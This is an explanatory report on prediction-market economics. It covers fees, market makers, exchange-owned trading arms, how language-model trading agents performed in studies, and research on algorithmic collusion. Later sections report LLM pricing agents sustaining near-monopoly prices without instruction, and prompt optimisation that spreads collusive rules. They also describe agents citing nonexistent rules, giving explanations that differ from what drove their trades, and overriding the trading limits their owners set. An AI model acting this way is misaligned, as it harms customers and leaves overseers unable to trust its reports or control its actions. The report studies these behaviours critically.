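Fees explain some of the losses. How Gambling Works' *Kalshi's Favorite Lie* gives the fee on 100 contracts at 50¢ as $1.75 for the taker and about 44¢ for the maker. A taker who pays $51.75 for an even chance of $100 loses about 3.4% of the money paid on average, even when the price is fair and the other side is slow.

Takers also tend to overpay for Yes. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bought too much Yes in markets that usually settled No. If a maker sells Yes at 10¢ on an event that happens 7% of the time and waits for the result, the maker earns an average of 3¢ without needing to be fast. Bartlett found that this surplus covers much of what makers lose to informed traders. Those losses were greater in contracts about a single company or person, yet spreads there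 were only slightly wider and makers earned twice as much per contract.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) covers about a day of trading in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Persistent makers gained $45,300 and retail accounts lost $66,700. Although speed should matter most in such short contracts, about 91% of the makers' profit came from holding the side that customers had underpriced until settlement, and less than 9% came from buying and selling beforehand.

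Speed still affects how these makers behave. Zang and colleagues explain that a fast taker will accept an offer left inside the range the price is about to move through, and the maker will lose money, so makers who stay in business keep their offers outside that range. Makers also withdraw much of their depth as a close contest nears its end, so anyone trading then finds fewer orders and worse prices.

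The 2024 US election provides the clearest evidence of how losses vary with trading activity, because Kalshi gave account records to two academics. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) calculated returns after fees as a share of the money traded.

| Trades per account | Share of accounts | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
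| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The first row depends heavily on one election result. Traders who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. If she had won, many of their losses would have been gains. The next two rows are better evidence of a general disadvantage. Accounts with 2 to 100 trades put slightly more than half of their money on Republican positions, which mostly won that year, and still lost nearly 10%. The busiest accounts earned only 1.5%, so their profits came from a small edge on each dollar and very large volume.

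Some bots make money by racing to trade event contracts. DL News reported that researchers at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Spain studied 86 million Polymarket bets and found that hundreds of users had made almost $40 million in a year from inconsistent prices. For example, if one person offers Yes at 47¢ and another offers No at 50¢, a trader who buys both pays 97¢ for a certain $1. The biggest accounts doing this looked automated. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) also describes fast traders who buy after an event has happened but before its market closes, when some standing orders still reflect the old odds.

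The $40 million is less than the bots' $131 million, though the two studies cover different periods and may count some of the same money. Nobody can measure the rest of the racing from Polymarket's ledger, because it records only completed trades, not the failed orders that Aquilina and colleagues used to find races in London. A customer whose 40¢ offer sold just after a court ruling appears in the ledger as a maker who made a bad trade.

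### When the exchange is also a trader

Some exchanges own a business that trades in their markets. Kalshi tells customers on its website that "there is no house", meaning that they bet against other users and the company doesn't profit when they lose. But its affiliate, Kalshi Trading, makes markets on the exchange and can profit from customers' losses. Davis-Diver described the dispute over this arrangement in *The American Prospect* in August 2026. Plaintiffs in an Oregon class action against Kalshi and Susquehanna, a large trading firm that makes markets on the exchange, call the arrangement a "banked house", no different from a sportsbook. Kalshi answers that stock exchanges and other derivatives markets also rely on market makers.

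An exchange-owned market maker can help customers by posting orders in a new contract when nobody else would, which gives them a price to trade against. But the owner of the exchange also sets the terms on which everyone competes. It could give its own trader lower fees, a faster connection or an early look at incoming orders, and customers would have trouble detecting any of these. The public evidence doesn't show that Kalshi Trading receives an early look or a faster connection.

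Kalshi openly favours market makers. Its membership agreement allows them fee discounts, rebates and a share of fee revenue. It also gives them a tool that cancels their standing orders if their connection drops, and acknowledges that such tools "may give market makers a trading advantage". In the 40¢ example, a professional whose connection fails before the court ruling loses nothing, because the tool cancels the offer. If a customer's phone runs out of battery, their offer stays open and the first bot to arrive can buy all 50 contracts.

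Davis-Diver also reports a study in which Kalshi's takers lost 1.12% per trade on average and makers gained the same. In the exchange's early days, before professional makers arrived, takers had gained. This reversal is weaker evidence against the professionals than it looks, because the customers changed as well, and inexperienced customers would have lost more against almost anyone. Susquehanna began making markets on Kalshi in April 2024, and a wave of new users followed that autumn, when the exchange began offering election contracts.

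Jordan Bender, a stock analyst, found that the worst-performing quarter of Kalshi's users lost an average of 28¢ per dollar bet, against 11¢ on other gambling sites, and suggested that professional traders might be the reason. Kalshi rejects the analysis. Outsiders now find it harder to check who is right, because Dune, the data company that published Kalshi's trading records, closed public access in May 2026 and began charging $40,000. Regulators can still demand the records, and Yang reported in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* that they have begun looking at the exchanges' trading businesses.

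### What counts as a bot

Della Vedova's definition classifies a trader as a bot at 1,000 trades, whether or not software places them. A football fan who places ten bets on each of 100 match days would count as a bot, while a language-model agent that buys event contracts twice a day would count as a person for more than a year. Bloomberg borrowed this definition, so the two results don't independently confirm that automation separates winners from losers.

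The number of trades also depends partly on results. An account that loses its deposit in the first week stops trading and stays in the low-activity group, while one that wins early keeps trading and may cross the threshold. High-activity accounts would therefore look somewhat better even if luck decided every trade. Akey and colleagues found that traders' monthly results persisted only modestly and warned that this kind of selection may be the cause.

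One trader on Polymarket may use several accounts, called wallets, and several people may share one. If a firm buys Yes in one wallet and No in another, the ledger shows a winner and a loser, although the firm has roughly broken even. A firm can also spread its trades over enough wallets to keep each below 1,000 trades, and its profits then count as gains by ordinary people.

Silverman and colleagues and Della Vedova both found that most bots lost money, although bots as a group profited because a few accounts won so much. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) shows that the supply of orders is also concentrated, with the top 1% of maker addresses accounting for 84.1% of maker volume. Someone who buys a bot and copies a common strategy is more likely to lose money than to be among the 823 big winners.

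None of these data identify which accounts use a language model, so they can't show whether the new agents are responsible for the losses or harmless. Exchanges could collect that information. Kalshi, for example, knows its customers' identities and receives all of their orders, including those that fail. If it also required accounts to declare when a language model was placing orders, a regulator could count how often agents' outdated orders lost money to faster bots, as Aquilina and O'Neill did for outdated orders in London shares.

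## How well language-model agents trade, and who pays for their mistakes

The best evidence on how language-model agents trade comes from researchers who ran them, and most of those agents lost money. In event contracts, other traders have so far profited from the agents' mistakes more often than the reverse.

### Six agents with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models of the time $10,000 each in a real Kalshi account and let them trade from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received current prices and a list of its holdings, could search the web, and placed orders without human approval. All six lost money, from 16.0% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Together they lost about $14,400 of their $60,000.

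The setup probably accounts for part of the loss. The agents chose from only 29 series of contracts, and weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each agent's settled positions. They were mostly betting on temperatures, perhaps against people with specialist forecasts. They also could not post standing orders, so they paid the spread on every trade. Zhang and colleagues note that spreads on event contracts are often 2¢ to 5¢.

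The same agents traded real money on Polymarket during the last four weeks and lost only 1.1% on average. They could search the whole exchange for contracts there, which may have helped. They also traded much less, making 481 trades in four weeks compared with 2,916 in eight weeks on Kalshi. One agent made no trades on Polymarket.

A smaller test shows how much the amount of trading matters. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the recorded order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026, covering the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York and two football games, and charged realistic fees. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-nano, a small and dated OpenAI model, and started each event with $1,000. It lost $110.62 in total, or 2.8%, and during the Bitcoin event its account fell as much as 36% from its peak. A program that traded at random lost only $5.13. A simple rule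 that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises made $66.68, nearly all of it on Bitcoin.

The language model lost far more money in total than the random program, but it also traded 25 times as many contracts. Per contract, it lost 5.3¢ and the random program lost 6.2¢. With only four events, the safest reading is that neither program had useful information and the language model lost more because it paid the cost of trading far more often.

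### Newer models against the market price

AI forecasting improved quickly during 2026. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Trading is harder, because an agent has to beat a price that already reflects the estimates of everyone who has traded, including professionals.

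Tao, Li and Fan (*ForecastGym*, 2026) ran this harder test on 150 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, starting on September 14, 2026. Every two days they recorded what four web search services returned for each question. They later gave one service's results to four models, all released before the questions opened, and asked for a probability at each date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

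They also simulated a trading rule. Whenever a forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points, the rule bought $1 of the side the model favoured, paying half the spread and Kalshi's fee.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Result per $1, held until the event settled | Result per $1, sold at the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | −5.7¢ | −13.8¢ |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | −3.8¢ | −12.7¢ |
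| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | −5.4¢ | −10.9¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | −3.7¢ | −12.4¢ |
| Market price | 0.176 | – | – |

Every model forecast less accurately than the market, and every model's trades lost money. The losses on contracts held until settlement have wide margins of error, which for GPT-5.6 Terra run from a loss of 29¢ to a gain of 19¢. The losses from selling early are statistically clear for three of the four models. Selling early incurs trading costs a second time, and when a model's forecast differed from the market price, the price tended to move further from the forecast. When Gemini could see the price and choose its own trades, it lost 5.4¢ per dollar, also with a wide margin of error.

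The models nearly matched the market on ordinary sports bets, and almost all of the gap came from other questions, such as album sales, review scores and economic decisions. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while market prices implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album opened with 61,000. Other traders evidently had sales or streaming data that the models' searches didn't find. Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the largest gaps to missing public information as to misreading, though they used Gemini to classify the causes.

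The models beat the market on at least one question. After critics' scores for a new release appeared online, all four models raised their estimates sharply while the market price still implied a chance below 50%, and the models were right. An agent that keeps checking for new information can therefore beat a price that traders have not yet updated.

The Kalshi losses of 16% to 31% are a poor guide to how much a late-2026 agent would lose, because the models, tools and contracts have changed. The finding that agents fall short of the market price has held up better in these later results. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol after the questions had settled, and its score of 0.208 is not clearly better than those of the top three models in the table. None of these tests covers the strongest models of November 2026, or an agent with paid data and unrestricted search.

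### Stocks, options and crypto

Robinhood's agents mostly trade stocks, and a rising market can make an unskilled agent look skilled. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) separated market gains from skill in 91 simulated runs of six models trading shares in 56 large US companies through the 2020 crash, the 2022 decline and the 2026 rally. The simulation included trading costs. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as growth shares, accounted for 78% of the return. No run showed a statistically significant gain beyond that. Wang also compared each decision with the same trade in a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would give 50.

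Luck also makes agents hard to compare. Two runs of the same model on identical data ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A customer whose agent is five points ahead of a friend's after a year may simply have been luckier.

Older simulations often reported large profits, partly because the models' training data covered the test period. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, cite a study in which agents' Sharpe ratios (return relative to volatility) fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the models' training data. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested agents around 598 company earnings announcements and reached the conclusion in its title. Returns also varied by year. Buying before every announcement, without AI, made 0.71% a trade in 2020 and lost 0.33% in 2026.

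Options are even harder for agents to trade. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents traded options that expired the same day, bet on earnings announcements and used options to adjust an existing portfolio. The typical return was negative in every task.

Some agents have made money. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) follows four agents for six and a half months and reports an average gain of 0.05% a trade after fees, or 50¢ on a $1,000 trade. The best agent averaged 0.84% and the worst lost 0.04%. Four agents are too few to show that such a small gain would last, and the overall figure includes trades from an August outage.

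The closest evidence on ordinary customers comes from two crypto platforms that DX Research Group runs. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's researchers, describes 3,505 customer accounts that traded 12 joke tokens with real money for 21 days in February and March. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. Only 16.2% of accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about 49¢ for every dollar. Customers together withdrew 92% of what they had put in, which suggests that larger accounts fared better or left much of their money idle.

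From June to August, agents on the second platform traded crypto futures with borrowed money, mostly in simulated accounts at live prices. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of agents made a profit, compared with 53% of retail accounts. Simulated trades did not move the price, which inflated the agents' results. The retail traders' results may also be inflated, because the sample came from a leaderboard.

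An agent could trade event contracts as well as the average human customer and still lose money. *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (Scripps News, 2026) reports survey results, and CBS News covered an analysis of accounts in which most people who bet on the midterms through Polymarket ended up with a loss.

### Why a good forecast can lose money

A forecast makes money only if the price is wrong by more than the cost of trading. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying out, with a best bid of 48¢ and a best offer of 52¢. An agent estimates that chance at 56% half the time and 44% the other half, so its forecasts are right on average.

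When the agent estimates a 56% chance of Yes, it buys Yes at 52¢, and when it estimates 44%, it buys No at 52¢. Either way, it expects to make 4¢ per contract. Both contracts are really worth 50¢, so it loses 2¢ on each, on average. Kalshi's taker fee adds about 1.75¢ per contract, which brings the average loss on 100 contracts to about $3.75. Averaging the two forecasts would cancel out their errors, but the agent loses money on both because it trades on each forecast separately.

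An agent that knows the true probability of an event can still lose money betting on it. If the probability is 53% and the agent buys at 52¢, it earns 1¢ on average before the fee and loses 0.75¢ after it. To break even, the agent needs the probability to be at least 53.75%, or more than 56% in a thin market with a 10¢ spread.

Posting a standing order avoids paying the spread but exposes the agent to better-informed traders. Suppose news is about to make a contract worth either 60¢ or 40¢, with equal odds, and the agent bids 48¢ without knowing which. If the news is bad, somebody who has read it will always sell to the agent. If the news is good, informed traders keep their contracts, and an uninformed person sells only one time in five. Over 100 bids, the agent buys 50 contracts worth 40¢ and 10 worth 60¢. They are worth 43.3¢ on average, so the agent loses an average of 4.7¢ on each, even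 though its estimate of 50¢ was right on average. A language-model agent would usually be too slow to cancel the bid when the news arrived.

How much an agent bets also affects the result. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applied five trading rules to one set of forecasts from an agent on Polymarket. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Betting more when the forecast differed more from the price lost 55.5%, because the agent's biggest disagreements with the market were often its biggest mistakes. A rule that rejected doubtful trades and limited the size of each bet made 15.9%.

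The profitable rule placed only 42 trades, and the forecasts it kept scored 0.258, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Its profit is therefore weak evidence of skill. The comparison between rules is more useful, because a customer could have lost 11% or 56% on the same forecasts depending on a setting unrelated to predicting events.

Thin markets might offer larger pricing errors to exploit. Crane and Strumpf found that no election model based on polls would have profited against Kalshi's presidential prices in 2024. In the much thinner contracts on House races, the models seemed to have an advantage, but the sample was small and covered six days. Senate contracts, which had forty times as much money, showed no advantage. The House contracts would also have needed enough depth for an agent to place a worthwhile bet.

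### Misread instructions and misplaced orders

Some agents lost money, or would have, for reasons unrelated to forecasting. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes several that DX Research Group found while testing its first platform. In 57% of sampled decisions to sell, the agent justified the trade with a rule that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The share fell to 3% after the developers removed legal-sounding wording and told the model that its past decisions were not precedents.

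Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Agents mentioned the 2.3% fee in 3% of their reasoning when the sentence about it was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% after the developers moved that sentence to the first paragraph. In another test, agents with trading activity set to 5, the highest level, traded less than agents set to 3, because the model treated rough targets in the instructions as fixed limits.

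The agents also misunderstood the tokens they held. The platform periodically eliminated a token and compensated its holders. When one token's price crashed during this process, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although keeping the token would have entitled the agents' owners to a share of the payout. The developers then added an explanation of the payout before the price data.

On the second platform, customers' written strategies often overrode the setting for how often to trade, so agents traded far more than their owners had chosen. Agents also typically took positions worth five times their stake, whether the market was calm or volatile. Forced closure ended 0.7% of positions opened in the calmest conditions and 4.3% of those opened in the most volatile. The developers tried requiring agents to calculate how far the price could fall before a position was forcibly closed.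 Agents that did the calculation had forced closures more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2%, and traded the same amounts as before.

Some mistakes were simple misreadings. Tao and colleagues asked whether more than 225 ships would cross the Panama Canal in a week when official limits allowed at most 226. The answer would be yes only if exactly 226 crossed, yet three models put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market price implied 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 football game for news of the coming match. In general, events that it rated about 5% likely happened 38% of the time, so an agent that trusted those estimates would have sold Yes contracts far too cheaply.

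Orders can fail even when the decision is sound. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Kalshi orders frequently failed because nobody was offering contracts at the agent's price. The agents also worked from prices fetched at the start of each cycle, which could be out of date by the time they decided. On the DX platform, models built a correct order 87% of the time in an early internal test and 96% after an upgrade. Adding ordinary software that checked balances, order sizes and price limits raised the rate to 99.9%.

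A customer can't rely on the agent to explain what went wrong. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, because the stated reason may differ from what produced the trade. They also report that agents don't reliably make the same decision when given the same information, so rerunning the agent may not reproduce the mistake.

### Who pays

The agent's owner is the first to pay for its mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues' six agents lost $14,400, the money went to the traders who took the other side and, through fees, to Kalshi. Owners may also pay to run the model. At $1 a day, as in the earlier market-making example, running costs would use up more than a fifth of a $1,700 account in a year.

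People who trade against a bad agent usually gain from its mistakes, and other traders may gain too. In the earlier example, 4% of 1,000 traders knew the outcome, and a market maker had to offer at 52¢ to break even. If agents with no useful information make another 1,000 trades, split evenly between buying and selling, only 2% of trades are informed and the break-even offer falls to 51¢. The losing agents' owners would in effect subsidise everyone else's trades, provided that competition forces makers to pass on the savings and the agents don't all trade in the same direction.

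Better agents would have the opposite effect. An agent that correctly interprets a critic's review before other people do is an informed trader, so market makers would have to widen their spreads. The agent's owner would gain, but small traders would pay more. People without agents can therefore be better off trading alongside incompetent agents than competent ones.

People who rely on the price can lose money without trading against an agent. In the drug-approval example, one agent's market order moved the last price from about 50¢ to 61¢. If the true chance is still 50%, a newcomer who trusts the displayed price and pays 61¢ overpays by 11¢ a contract, and a Public customer whose plan sells shares when the odds pass 60% would sell them for no good reason.

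Tao and colleagues blended the four models' average forecast with the market price, which gives a rough idea of how much agents could distort prices. Giving the models one-fifth of the weight raised the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.179, a barely noticeable loss of accuracy, and giving them half raised it to 0.189. The models' average alone scored 0.219, so if such agents came to dominate trading in a contract, its price would be a noticeably worse forecast.

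## Whether trading agents collude without being told to

Agents can also cost other traders money without making any mistakes. Agents that post orders, called makers, might keep their prices high without exchanging a message, which is tacit collusion. In a cartel, makers keep prices high by agreement, for example by settling in a chat group that none of them will offer a contract below 55¢.

Makers can also quote similar prices without colluding, which economists call parallel behaviour. Suppose bad news makes a contract riskier to quote, and both makers raise their offers from 52¢ to 55¢ within a minute. Each may only be covering the losses it now expects from better-informed traders. In that case an offer of 54¢ would lose money. If the makers are colluding, an offer of 54¢ would be profitable, and only the threat of a price war stops either maker from quoting it.

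### When the threat of a price war is enough

Suppose two makers quote the same contract every day. Each earns πC a day while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns πD that day, but after that the two compete and each earns πN a day. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is today's value of a dollar due tomorrow. It reflects impatience and the chance that there will be no business tomorrow.

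A maker that never undercuts collects πC + δπC + δ²πC and so on, which adds up to πC/(1 − δ). A maker that undercuts collects πD once and πN every day after that, which is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as profitable when

πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for tacit collusion to last:

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

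The numerator is the one-day gain from undercutting, and the denominator is that gain plus what the price war costs the maker each day afterwards.

If customers buy 1,000 contracts a day from two makers who share the business equally, each maker earns $15 a day at a margin of 3¢ and $5 at the competitive margin of 1¢. A maker that cuts its margin to 2.9¢ while the other stays at 3¢ sells all 1,000 contracts and earns $29 that day. It gains $14 once, then loses $10 a day after competition brings the margin down to 1¢, so δ must be at least 14/24, or about 0.58, for collusion to last.

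If prices can move only in whole cents, the best undercut is a 2¢ margin, which earns $20. The one-day gain falls to $5, and δ need only be 5/15, or 0.33. A large price step therefore makes collusion easier. It can even sustain a margin without any threat, because two makers at 2¢ earn $10 each, and one that cut to 1¢ and took every customer would also earn $10. A finer step does allow a harsher price war. If margins fell to 0.1¢, each maker would earn 50¢ a day, and the required δ would drop from 0.58 to 0.49, still well above 0.33.

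Collusion gets harder as makers join, because each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to win. With the same 3¢ and 1¢ margins, the lowest workable δ is:

| Makers | Price step of 0.1¢ | Price step of 1¢ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A dollar tomorrow is worth almost the same as a dollar today, so in practice δ is mostly the chance that the same makers will meet again. The "day" in the example stands for the time a rival takes to respond. If the rival's software checks the book every minute, an undercutter gets the extra sales for one minute, and both makers will almost certainly still be there a minute later. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) makes the related point that high-frequency trading could lead securities dealers to collude much sooner than online shops would.

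### Programs that learn to hold back

The most detailed study of collusion among AI traders, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), uses simple programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. These programs are takers with private information. When they know that an asset is worth more than its price, colluding means buying less of it than competitors would, rather than keeping a spread wide. Buying less preserves their profits because each purchase pushes the price up and leaves less profit for everyone who shares the information.

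In each period of the simulation, a new asset appears and pays its true value at the end, as an option close to expiry does. Two learning programs see that value in advance and choose how much to trade. A "noise trader" adds a random order. A market maker sees only the combined total of these orders and sets a price. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. The programs record their profits when the asset pays out.

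Each program uses Q-learning, which keeps a score for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last price and the values of the last and current assets. A program begins by choosing orders at random and gradually favours those with the best scores. Dou and colleagues ran each of 1,000 sessions until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

On a scale from 0 for full competition to 1 for a perfect cartel, the trading programs' profits reached about 0.75 when there was little random trading. Their profits were about 10% higher than under competition.

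The programs sustained these profits with a price trigger. Both traded gently if the last price had moved moderately in response to the asset's value, and aggressively if it had moved too far. The researchers tested this by adding an unexpected order to the market. An order about 0.25% as large as a program's usual one had no effect. An order between 2.5% and 15% of the usual size made both programs trade aggressively in the next period, which hurt their own profits, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. When the researchers deleted the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profits disappeared.

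The programs reached this arrangement without reasoning about each other. Against a rival choosing at random, large orders looked best. Once both programs placed large orders, profits were poor and the scores for those orders fell. The programs then found by occasional experiment that small orders earned more after a moderate price move. When both placed small orders, the next price move was also moderate, which reinforced the habit.

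With a lot of random trading, a program can infer little from the last price about what its rival did, so the trigger can't work. The programs still earned more than competitive profits, because they shared a learning bias. Suppose a program places a large order to buy just as the random trader is also buying. The price jumps and the program overpays. It then gives large orders a very low score and rarely tries them again, so the score stays wrong. If the random trader sells instead, the large order earns an unusually large profit. The program repeats it, and later results correct the score. Because only the scores that are too low persist, both programs end up trading too little.

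Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one program to trade more for a single period. It earned more, and its rival lost money but did not respond. They call the trigger "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity". They count both as collusion but acknowledge that an earlier definition, which requires punishment, might exclude the bias. The distinction matters in a real market because a better trader could take the profits that the biased programs leave behind.

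The trigger emerged only when there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news. Otherwise the bias dominated. Profits were lowest at intermediate levels of random trading. As the formula predicts, more patient programs colluded more successfully through the trigger, while patience made little difference to the bias. Adding traders eventually weakened both.

Either way, more collusion meant a less liquid market, with prices that reflected less of the programs' information and were further from the asset's value. In the case with little random trading, each program earned about 54 units and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. Collusion raised profits by only about 10%, so most of that loss came from trading against better-informed programs, and the investors would have lost about 98 without collusion.

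An event contract resembles these assets in that it pays a fixed value on a known event and attracts people who don't follow the news closely. But the programs needed at least 20 million periods for their behavior to stabilize, which is more than seven months of continuous trading at one trade a second. They would therefore have to learn in a simulator, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds' programs often do. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, can't tell a laboratory from the field. This doesn't establish that the simulated market is similar enough to the real one.

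Learning programs don't always collude, either. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a stronger program competing with another market maker took much of the order flow and narrowed the average spread. (Goldstein also describes more advanced programs that learned to inflate prices together, which is a form of manipulation.)

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need millions of rounds of practice, because they were trained on a great deal of text about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments, begun in late 2023, in which two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't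 mention collusion or price wars. With prices scaled so that each product cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged $1.92.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The version that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices averaged $1.69. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, and the difference between them came from wording that a customer might choose without much thought.

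The agents' notes suggest that they tried to avoid retaliation. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its behavior, so Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. Agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, and these cuts faded over several rounds.

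Telling the agents to be impatient had no such effect. Fish and colleagues added a line to the milder instructions saying that profit is better sooner than later, which means a lower δ in the formula. The average price was almost unchanged at $1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all made the model pay more attention to it.

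The finding also held for a newer model. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was $1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), three leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also kept prices above the competitive level in a market with three sellers. Small open models mostly charged less than the competitive price, so collusion doesn't seem to go away as models improve.

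Fish and colleagues also ran an auction that is closer to trading. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. The setup resembles two makers competing to buy a contract from an impatient seller, and competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. Each agent earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions noted that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when they noted that higher bids win more often.

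A double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices, is even closer to an order book. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues tested language models as sellers in a double auction and found that they colluded more when they could message each other. Agreeing on prices by message is explicit collusion, so this result is weak evidence about tacit collusion. The experiment does match the situation Roberts asked about, in which Robinhood's agents confer with each other.

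A customer could also end up with a colluding agent by choosing whichever one makes the most money. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), software repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions with profit as the only goal. The new instructions included rules such as keeping a stable discount relative to a rival and avoiding ties. Agents using them held prices steadier than agents using the original instructions, and the new instructions also worked in market configurations that weren't used to develop them. Somebody who sells tested trading instructions could therefore spread collusion without meaning to.

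### Unlike rivals and larger groups

Most of these tests put copies of one model against each other. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. The table shows the sellers' profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%).

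| Sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | $1.55 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

In most runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. Agents also priced too high in four Gemini runs, where they all opened at $3.00 and stayed there. They described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, although each was earning less than half the competitive profit. High prices from language models can therefore simply be pricing mistakes, which hurt buyers as much as collusion does but are easy for a competitor to undercut.

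Even the successful colluders, Gemini and Claude, cut their prices after a new undercut only about one time in five once the first 30 rounds had passed. In mixed markets, the models that priced slightly below the others earned the most. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, and Claude more than Gemini, although Gemini had done the most to raise the price.

Mixing models had no consistent effect on profits. On average, sellers captured 31% of the extra monopoly profit in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a gap that could be due to chance. Differences in the agents' instructions or information seem to matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) found that two patient agents using an open DeepSeek model charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was told to maximise only immediate profit, and to 7%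 when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled, and the markup was between 2% and 8%.

When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, the same differences in patience and data did less to break collusion. The markup was 57% for two patient agents, 36% when one was impatient and 42% when one had less data. A short instruction not to collude brought GPT-5-mini's prices to or below the competitive level. Such an instruction may not reliably protect customers, because Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the instructions alone did not reduce collusion.

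The evidence on how the number of sellers affects collusion is also mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that markups fell from 36% with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. But in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where five firms run by GPT-4 set output instead of prices, prices stayed above the competitive level because the leading firms held back output.

### From shops to event contracts

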